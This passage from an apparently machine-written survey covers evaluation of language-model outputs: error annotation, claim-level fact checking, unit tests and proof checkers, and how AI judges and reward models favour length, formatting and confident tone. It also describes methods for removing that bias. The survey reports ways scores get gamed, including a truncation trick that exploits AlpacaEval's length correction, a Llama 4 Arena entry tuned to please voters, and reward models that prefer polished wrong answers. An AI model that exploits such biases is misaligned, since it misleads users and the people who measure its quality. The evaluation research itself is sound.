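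Two older automatic systems, one of them based on GPT-4o, covered 33% to 44% of the RATE errors, more than WMT's annotators did. *Beyond Prompts* reports that ORBIT, a newer AI evaluator, finds errors about as well as experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

An AI judge's score may not depend on the errors it lists. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested three open models that listed the errors in a text, explained them and then scored it. The researchers altered the list and had the model score the text again. In one test, they added a maximum-severity error covering the whole text, with an explanation that it "completely compromises" the quality. When the models judged whether news summaries matched their articles, the score stayed the same in 49% to 76% of cases, depending on the model.

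MQM avoids this problem because a formula calculates the score from the errors. An AI judge can use a formula too, but Terentowicz and colleagues note that one metric of this kind agrees less well with human ratings. Human ratings may themselves reward polish, though, so better agreement with them may not justify giving up the formula.

### Marking unsupported statements in summaries

Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark every span of a summary that the article did not support. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had annotators judge whether the article supported each sentence of a summary and choose one or more error types for each unsupported sentence.

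The examples below refer to an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which American regulators approved in 2019. Scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA, then identified possible vaccines and finally run clinical trials.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The action or relation | Regulators rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | Who or what took part | Regulators approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
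| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | Regulators approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say…", with no earlier mention of the scientists |
| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects statements | Scientists ran the trials and then sequenced the DNA. |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | China has started trials of a vaccine. |
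| Grammar | The sentence is too broken to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Annotators ignored minor grammar mistakes, so clumsy writing counted against a summary only if it made the meaning unclear. They saw each sentence in the context of the whole summary, because they could detect coreference and discourse errors only by reading a sentence with the ones around it.

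The annotators were crowdworkers, but they had to complete a tutorial and score above 85% on a test. Pagnoni and colleagues kept checking them during the work with planted errors. Three people judged each of 4,942 sentences. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 0 again means chance and 1 perfect agreement), was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual but only 0.39 on the type of error. The majority verdict on whether a sentence was factual agreed closely with an expert's (kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences). In a pilot study, ratings of whole summaries on a scale had produced lower agreement.

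These results contrast with ordinary crowd ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues compared crowdworkers' ratings of how well news summaries matched their articles, on a scale from 1 to 5, with ratings by people who develop summarization systems. The crowdworkers gave low ratings to only 17% of the summaries that the developers rated low, and only 8% of the crowdworkers' low ratings were for such summaries. For GPT-4, the figures were 71% and 65%. The two studies used different summaries and experts, so they do not show whether training, payment or the sentence-by-sentence task made the FRANK crowdworkers much more reliable.

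Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one factual error in 60% of the summaries. On news from CNN and the Daily Mail, the two pretrained systems made errors in about a quarter of their summaries, while two older systems made them in 62% and 74%. Coreference and discourse errors, which a reader can find only by comparing sentences, made up a larger share of the pretrained systems' mistakes than of the older systems'.

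FRANK does not record omissions, so a summary that reports a drug's approval but leaves out its most serious side effect can pass every sentence-level check.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Long answers often mix true and false statements within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore divided model-written biographies into short claims with one piece of information each, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The score is simple:

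FActScore = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a news item states that the Alder Bridge, designed by Maria Holt, opened in 1932 and crosses the River Senn, and that engineers closed it in March because of cracks in two cables. A model writes: "The Alder Bridge, Maria Holt's graceful masterpiece, has crossed the River Senn since 1923. Engineers closed it in March after a routine inspection found cracks in two cables."

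| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge crosses the River Senn. | Supported |
| Maria Holt designed it. | Supported |
| It opened in 1923. | Contradicted |
| Engineers closed it in March. | Supported |
| They closed it because of cracks in two cables. | Supported |
| A routine inspection found the cracks. | Not in the source |

The answer scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. Writing out the claims removes the praise in "graceful masterpiece" and most of the tone, which makes it harder for polish to influence the verdict. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's fluent biographies.

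They estimated that paying people to check 6,500 biographies would have cost $26,000, or $4 each. Their automatic version, which used a language model to check the claims against retrieved passages, produced scores within about two percentage points of those based on human checks. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) used Google searches instead of Wikipedia. Their system, SAFE, agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of claims and cost less than a twentieth as much. The researchers judged SAFE to be right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements.

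The score measures only the claims that an answer makes, so an answer can score well while leaving out important facts. If the model writes just "Maria Holt designed the Alder Bridge, which crosses the River Senn," it scores 100%, even though it doesn't tell drivers that the bridge is closed. Adding four trivial facts, such as that the bridge has cables and that the Senn is a river, also raises the original answer's score from 67% to 80% without correcting either error.

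Wei and colleagues addressed omissions by adding a measure of how much the answer covers. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score is

2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

where precision is the share of claims with support. These are the results for the bridge with *K* set to 4:

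| Answer | Precision | Coverage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Shortened to two claims | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Original with four trivial claims | 80% | 100% | 89% |

The shortened answer now scores below the original, but the padded one still scores highest. SAFE leaves out claims that are irrelevant to the question, which removes some padding, but a claim can be both relevant and trivial. The formula also gives every supported claim equal weight, so the closure of the bridge counts no more than the name of its designer.

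*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that handles omissions differently. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request about it. AI judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't properly address the request. A remaining answer counts as correct only if the document supports everything in it. If the user had asked whether the bridge was open, the shortened answer would fail the first step and the original would fail the second. Under this rule, trivial claims cannot make up for an error, but an answer with one wrong date scores the same as one full of inventions. The first step also depends on an AI judge's overall impression of whether the answer is adequate.

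Checking claims separately can miss errors in how they fit together. If a model wrongly writes that engineers closed a bridge years before they found cracks in it, a checker that sees only the claims "engineers found cracks" and "engineers closed the bridge" may accept both. FRANK classifies this as a discourse error. To catch it, the evaluator has to check the connection as its own claim. How finely the evaluator splits sentences also changes the score, because one long true sentence can count as two supported claims or five.

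### Answering questions from the text alone

Evaluators can have readers use a translation instead of judging it. They write questions whose answers are in the source, give readers only the translation and count the correct answers. For the leaflet, the question might be whether patients may take the medicine with food. Readers who rely on the fluent translation will wrongly answer yes, which exposes the error even if nobody notices it while reading. Freitag and colleagues mention this method among earlier alternatives to ratings, along with a gap-filling test in which readers fill in words missing from a human translation, using the machine translation as a hint.

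Readers can guess some answers, so the evaluator needs a comparison. Suppose people answer 40% of the questions correctly without any text, 90% with a good human translation and 70% with the machine translation. The machine translation then provides (70 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 60%, of the benefit of the human one.

This method doesn't completely separate polish from correctness, because clumsy wording can still lower the score, as it did in the survey by Martindale and Carpuat. With this method, though, clumsy wording lowers the score only when it keeps readers from understanding the text, which is a good reason to penalize it. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues followed a similar principle by measuring whether customers had bought a suitable product.

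The method takes considerable effort. Someone has to write good questions for each text, and a reader who has seen one translation of it cannot give unbiased answers about another. The test also misses errors that the questions don't cover, so the reversed warning goes unnoticed if no question is about food.

Software can produce the questions more cheaply, but early attempts worked badly. The metrics FEQA and QAGS work like the question-answering score that Maynez and colleagues tested, with questions generated from the summary. Pagnoni and colleagues measured how well these and other metrics matched human judgements of factuality. After adjusting for differences between systems and between datasets, they found correlations of 0.00 for FEQA and 0.06 for QAGS. The word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 did better at 0.14, and the best factuality metric, FactCC, reached 0.20.

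The adjustment was important because FEQA's scores rose with human judgements across all the summaries together, but the relation almost disappeared among summaries by the same system. The metric could therefore look useful even though it would barely help a developer find which of a system's summaries were wrong.

Both metrics did especially badly on errors in how sentences connect, and Pagnoni and colleagues suspect that this was because they were trained on questions about names and things. This design also cannot detect omissions, because its questions come from the summary. The version with human readers can, because its questions come from the source. The software dates from 2020, and current language models would probably write and answer questions much better, but the questions would still need to cover the right points.

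### Running programs and checking proofs

An evaluator can test a computer program without reading it. A *unit test* runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Clear comments and a confident explanation cannot change the outcome. The test is easy to repeat once someone has written it.

Passing tests shows only that a program works on the tested inputs. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, many programs passed the two simplest tests but failed others. Tests can also be too strict. If a task requires a program to show an error message when a list is empty, but the test accepts only the words "List is empty", a program that shows "No items found" fails even though it does what the task requires.

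SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark, measures whether a model can fix real problems in existing software, and uses the projects' tests to grade the results. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Polish doesn't affect a score based on such tests, but the score can still be wrong, and a developer who trains a model on it teaches the model to guess details missing from the task description.

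Mathematics allows a stricter check. A *proof checker* such as Lean is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic from the axioms and results already proved. Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every case of the theorem.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The checker rejects a formal proof that depends on a wrong sign, however well the paper reads. For the other papers, readers had to judge the written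 argument, in which a wrong sign can look as convincing as a right one.

Writing a proof in a formal language takes extra work, and most text has no formal version. Nobody can test a news summary by running it, or prove that a translation is faithful. Even in mathematics, people have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the checker verifies only that the proof establishes this statement, not that it matches the one in the paper. A careless formal version might begin "for every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3". No such number exists, so any conclusion about it has a valid proof, and the checker will accept the theorem.

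## Tests and statistics that hold style constant

Unit tests and proof checkers suit only a small part of what models write, so most evaluations still depend on a judge who sees an answer's style as well as its content. Researchers can measure how much style affects the judge in two ways. They can rewrite answers so that only the style changes, then check whether the verdict changes too. Or they can keep the original answers, estimate from thousands of verdicts how much length or layout helped an answer win, and subtract that amount from the scores.

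### Three styles and nine pairings

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses rewriting to test reward models. It has 1,327 requests from general chat, safety, mathematics and programming, each with a correct and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a reward model couldn't pick the correct one by recognizing a stronger model's style.

For the chat questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators confirmed that the originals were right and the altered versions wrong. For mathematics and programming, known solutions and unit tests determined which answers were correct. For safety, the correct response was to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

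The original answers were mostly detailed and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o rewrote each one twice, once without the Markdown and once as a short summary. Pairing the three versions of the correct answer with the three versions of the wrong one gives nine pairs per request. The table shows invented results for a judge biased toward elaborate answers. Each number is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

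| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Detailed | 90 | 72 | 55 |
| Detailed, with Markdown | 95 | 85 | 68 |

Liu, Yao and colleagues calculate three averages from such a table:

- Easy accuracy covers the pairings in which the correct answer is the more elaborate one. Here it is (90 + 95 + 85) / 3, or 90%.
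- Normal accuracy covers the pairings in which both answers have the same style. Here it is (70 + 72 + 68) / 3, or 70%.
- Hard accuracy covers the pairings in which the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Here it is (40 + 25 + 55) / 3, or 40%.

The nine numbers average 67%. A judge that ignored style and chose correctly 67% of the time in every pairing would have the same average but no gap between easy and hard pairs. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer, regardless of correctness, would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones, and would have to guess on normal pairs. Metrics that relied on copying failed in a similar way when Durmus and colleagues compared summarizers that all copied little.

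### Results on RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These four were among the 20 with the best overall averages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average, but on hard pairs it did worse than random guessing, choosing the correct answer in only 28.4% of those in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the wrong answer was the elaborate one.

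A rough calculation shows how much style counted for the Skywork model. Suppose that correctness and a more elaborate style each add a fixed amount to the log odds of winning, as they would in the Bradley-Terry model. On easy pairs the two work together, and on hard pairs they work against each other:

correctness + style = ln(89.0 / 11.0) = 2.09

correctness − style = ln(46.6 / 53.4) = −0.14

Correctness is then worth 0.98 and style 1.11, so the more elaborate style counted slightly more than correctness. These values predict a normal accuracy of 73%, close to the actual 74.7%. The calculation pools four subjects in which the model performed very differently, so the exact values mean little.

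Some recent reward models still have the same problem. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained one from Google's Gemma 2 that scored 87.6% on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones. They consider the most robust reward models to be a series whose developers trained it on 26 million comparisons selected from a pool of 40 million. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *BiasReducer*, and a small one from this series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, had the best hard accuracy. It scored 60.0% before debiasing, when the five averaged 52.5%, and 66.9% after.

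Liu, Yao and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's RM-Bench scores predict the behavior of a language model trained with it. They compared four language models, each trained with a different reward model. Those whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat depended less on length and Markdown for their own benchmark scores. On tests of mathematics, programming and safety, the language models' results correlated at 0.55 with their reward models' scores on RM-Bench and at 0.21 with those on RewardBench, an older benchmark. Neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.51), and four reward models are too few for a firm conclusion.

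### Attractive answers that are worse

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test for AI judges. The judge compares an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that doesn't but may look more attractive. For example, if a user asks for only the names of five cities, a bare list follows the instruction and a charming paragraph about each city does not. The judge needs no outside knowledge to see this, so a wrong verdict is less likely to come from ignorance than it is when the judge has to spot factual errors.

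AI judges built on 2023 models differed more in performance on LLMBar than on earlier tests. Even the best had substantial room for improvement, though better prompts brought them closer to human performance.

JudgeBiasBench covers more kinds of bias, twelve in all. They include length, citations, formatting, flattery and emotional tone, as well as influences outside the answer, such as its position or a claim that most people prefer it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove a feature, such as confident wording, from the better answer and add it to the worse one. In the paper's illustration, one answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater.

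To separate bias from ignorance, Zhou and colleagues count only the pairs that a judge got right before the change:

bias sensitivity = verdicts that went from right to wrong / verdicts that were right before

| Judge | Right before the change | Bias sensitivity | Verdicts from right to wrong | Verdicts from wrong to right | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 47.6% |
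| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 81.8% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, given that each judge saw 4,504 pairs. It shows that bias sensitivity can mislead when read alone, because a judge whose verdicts sometimes change at random will also turn some right verdicts into wrong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 10.2% of its right verdicts, but it also corrected many wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

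Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.0% and 83.1%, had bias sensitivities of 11.4% and 23.3%. A developer who chose between them by that accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the more robust one.

To check that the rewriting had not changed which answer was better, Zhou and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the rewritten pairs, and kept only those in which its choice matched the original human choice. Of the 500 pairs for length bias, 291 remained. This check removes pairs in which the rewriting spoiled the better answer, but it also removes pairs in which the extra polish led Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the worse one. The benchmark may therefore underestimate the biases of judges with similar weaknesses.

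Citations changed only 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, but invented citations misled a newer Claude model much more often in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The filter may be one reason for the difference. The two teams also used different questions and wrote the citations differently.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Rewriting gives precise tests but can't correct a leaderboard that already contains thousands of verdicts, so evaluators use regression for that. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

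Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts on each model:

P(model preferred) = sigmoid(*a* + φ × tanh(*L* / *s*) + *c* × *g*)

Here *a* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *L* is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each additional sentence matters less than the one before. φ measures how much length helped. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, *g*, and *c* measures how differently the model and the baseline respond to it.

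The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions over all the instructions, with *L* set to zero. Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, so that *a* and *c* are zero, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer and φ is 1. The formula gives a win probability of sigmoid(tanh(1)), or 68%, compared with 50% without the length term.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking models to be brief or detailed. Asking the baseline model for concise answers lowered its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. The length-controlled win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Some of the remaining loss for concise answers may be fair, since a brief answer can leave out something useful.

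The correction helped models that wrote shorter answers. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several preference-trained open models each fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the developers of open models had exploited AlpacaEval's preference for length.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena rankings are based on people's votes, which may also reward length. The increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than Arena voters did, just as GPT-4 favoured them more than the crowdworkers did in Wu and Aji's experiment.

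A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues truncated most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%. But because the truncated answers always lost and the intact ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

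The problem can also arise by accident, in a less extreme form. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate is reliable only if each model gives both long and short answers. If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the data contain no examples of its performance at equal length, so the prediction is an extrapolation. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

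### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, made a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Each model has a strength β. The four *z* values describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. Before scaling, each is

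(amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in both answers together)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together from all the votes, but the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Each γ is the same for every model, unlike AlpacaEval's φ, which is specific to one model.

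Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time against an equally strong rival. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features the regression includes.

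When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first. Among votes on difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, so the new order looked more plausible to them. They did not compare it with an independent measure of correctness.

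### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, took second place in the Arena. With style control it was fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta had released a different version to the public, which came 32nd when the Arena added it a few days later.

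The site, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, had called the version experimental but had not explained how it differed. In a statement Willison also quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules for entries.

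Style control corrected part of the problem, lowering the experimental Maverick by three places. It could not correct for the emoticons or the cheerful tone, because the regression had no terms for them. Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a later version that also counts emojis and has an AI model classify the tone of each answer. With these additions, Maverick and Grok-3 dropped further, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had won 64% of their matchups against neutral ones.

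The case shows that a developer can gain from any appealing feature that the regression doesn't include. The gap between fifth and 32nd place doesn't measure how much style the adjustment missed, though, because the public version may also have been worse in substance, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often small.

The Arena has continued to add terms to its Bradley-Terry fit as it finds new biases. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into contests between two models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns also had an advantage. The fit now has a term for each of these biases.

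### Weaknesses of adjustment and rewriting

Adjusting for style can take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. Suppose voters value the explanation and do not care about length. Longer answers will still win more often, so the length coefficient will be positive, and a model that explains its reasoning will lose part of its score. Even a very negative tone, which beat a neutral one in 54% of the Arena's contests, is sometimes what the user wanted, since some users ask the model to make fun of them.

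Rewriting avoids this difficulty in principle, because the experimenter decides which answer gets which style, but it is hard to change only the style. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the correct answers average 423 tokens with Markdown and 40 in the concise version, so the concise version must lose some content. If it leaves out the sentence with the error, a wrong answer is no longer wrong. Pairs in the same style can also differ in length. The detailed plain-text answers to chat questions average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, so a bias toward length would favor the wrong ones. In JudgeBiasBench, removing a citation or an exact figure from the better answer may remove part of what made it better.

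Evaluators can combine the two methods. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests asking a model for shorter or longer answers when its normal ones vary too little in length for the regression. LMSYS planned trials that would randomize length and Markdown, so that the style of the answers shown to real voters would be independent of their quality.

Neither method can establish that the preferred answer is correct. RM-Bench can measure correctness because annotators, known solutions and unit tests established which answers were right. JudgeBiasBench and Arena-StyleConflict start from people's preferences. Liu, Miao and colleagues used Arena-StyleConflict, a set of Arena votes, to test reward models on pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice. The small Skywork model that did best on RM-Bench's hard pairs matched only 22.9% of these votes. The model may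 have followed style, but the voters may also have chosen the wrong answer in some pairs.

The same uncertainty applies to an adjusted leaderboard. If voters overlook a false claim as easily in a short, plain answer as in a long, formatted one, the claim doesn't lower the model's score, even after the score is adjusted for length and Markdown.

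## Removing surface bias from reward models

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long or confident answers can try to remove that preference before using the reward model for training. Most methods target one or a few surface features and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. They often work on the benchmarks that revealed the bias, but there is less evidence on whether a language model trained with the corrected reward gives better answers.

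### Subtracting length from the reward

The simplest correction is a fixed penalty for length:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

Suppose a 400-token answer has a reward of 3, a 150-token answer has a reward of 2, and the developer subtracts 0.5 points per 100 tokens. The long answer drops to 1 and the short one to 1.25, so the short answer now scores higher. That is the right result if the extra 250 tokens were padding, but not if they contained something the reader needed.

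The developer can also estimate the penalty from data. A linear fit gives the average rise in reward per token, which the developer then subtracts for each token in the response. A published method, *post-hoc reward calibration*, fits a curve instead.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character with the fitted curve and with a method of their own. They tested all three on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. These are the results for a reward model called FsfairX:

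| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Changing selected neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fixed penalty gained more on hard pairs than it lost on easy ones. The fitted curve reversed the bias, so FsfairX did much better when the correct answer was the plain one. Average accuracy stayed the same, so it would not have revealed the reversal. On GRM, a smaller reward model, the curve almost removed the bias by this measure, with 69.5% accuracy on easy pairs and 67.0% on hard ones.

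### Changing signals inside the reward model

To reduce surface bias, Shinoda and colleagues propose fixing the values of some of the reward model's neurons. They measured how closely each neuron's activity followed five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words that also appear in the question. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method sets each selected neuron to its median value across 500 benchmark examples, so that their values no longer vary between answers. This changes less than 2% of the neurons and requires no retraining.

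In one example, FsfairX gave a slightly higher score to a long, formatted answer that attributed autumn colours to an invented "autumn hormone" than to a short correct one. After the change, the correct answer scored higher. Across RM-Bench, though, the method had little effect. Accuracy on hard pairs fell slightly for FsfairX and rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM.

The neuron method did better when Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. With GRM choosing the pairs, it raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% and its ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. The answers stayed about the same length, so the gain probably did not come from a weaker preference for length. The fixed penalty raised the length-controlled rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the ordinary rate to 40.2%. When GRM chose pairs for a Gemma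 model, the neuron method raised the length-controlled rate only slightly and lowered the ordinary rate.

### Changing the training objective or the data

Other methods try to keep the reward model from learning the bias in the first place. Li and colleagues add a small classifier that learns to predict, from the reward model's internal representations, which of two answers is longer. The reward model then trains on two goals at once:

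total loss = error in predicting raters' choices + λ × information about length

The second term estimates how much information the representations contain about length, and λ sets its weight. Durmus and colleagues used a similar idea to make a summarization metric rely less on copying.

The new objective lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest among the methods Li and colleagues compared, but it is still strong, and some of it may reflect longer answers being better. The objective worked better on formatting. On the data with mislabelled formatting pairs, it lowered the win rate of bold versions from 89.0% to 51.2% and that of list versions from 92.5% to 52.0%. Removing the format-biased examples worked about as well on this test, but it lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories that the paper reports, while the new objective raised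 accuracy in three and lowered it in one.

Li and colleagues also used their length-corrected reward model for RLHF. A Llama 3.1 model trained with it averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 61.4% with a fixed penalty on length. A second Llama model averaged 59.3%, compared with 55.7% for the baseline and 56.5% with the penalty.

Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary objective but changed how much each training pair counts. They sampled many slight variations of a trained reward model and recorded their errors on the training pairs and on RM-Bench. If variations with lower error on a training pair also tend to have lower error on hard benchmark pairs, giving that training pair more weight should make the reward model better at hard pairs. They calculated a weight for every training pair, aiming for better results on hard benchmark pairs and worse ones on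 easy pairs, and retrained the reward model.

On RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones, so the average barely changed. A version with separate targets for each subject gained 10.2 points on hard pairs, lost 5.6 on easy ones and raised the average by 1.7, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which was not part of the target. Because RM-Bench was used both to set the targets and to measure the results, the gains on it may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere.

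Lamparth and colleagues report that, as a side effect, the simpler version lowered accuracy by 44 points on the easy pairs for harmless requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to a small group of training pairs in which a long, compliant answer had beaten a short refusal. The new weights reduced the influence of these pairs, so the reward model more often scored refusals higher.

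### Choosing corrections for each set of answers

A reward model may rely on length for one kind of request and on confident wording for another. BiasReducer, a method by Liu, Miao and colleagues, therefore chooses its corrections separately for each new set of answers. It changes only the last step of the reward model, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of internal signals.

BiasReducer first uses answers rewritten to be longer, shorter, more confident and so on to learn which signals go with each of seven features. It then prepares a correction for each feature. Given new answers, it ranks the features by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each correction would change the rewards, and applies up to four corrections. It doesn't require labels showing which answers are better.

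Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On Arena votes where style conflicts with the human choice, agreement rose from 32.8% to 50.8%.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two language models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each request and training favours those that score above the group's average. Training with the uncorrected reward lengthened a Qwen model's answers from 274 to 331 words on average. With the corrected reward, the answers averaged 285 words, and an AI judge rated them 4.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the uncorrected reward. A Llama model's answers were shorter and less sycophantic with the corrected reward, and their quality rating was the same. The quality ratings were general impressions and did not involve checking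 facts.

### How a bias can move to another feature

Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens to the features that a developer does not correct. They define a *single-axis correction* as any change to a reward that reduces its dependence on one named feature, as measured on a fixed set of answers, the checking data. In the basic version, the developer fits the reward as a weighted sum of features and removes one of them:

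reward = *a* × length + *b* × confidence + … + remainder

corrected reward = reward − *a* × length

The correction makes the fitted weight for length exactly zero on the checking data and leaves the other weights unchanged, so testing that weight on the same data is certain to succeed. But a language model trained with the corrected reward writes new answers, in which length, confidence and correctness may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues call this difference the *measurement-versus-optimization gap*.

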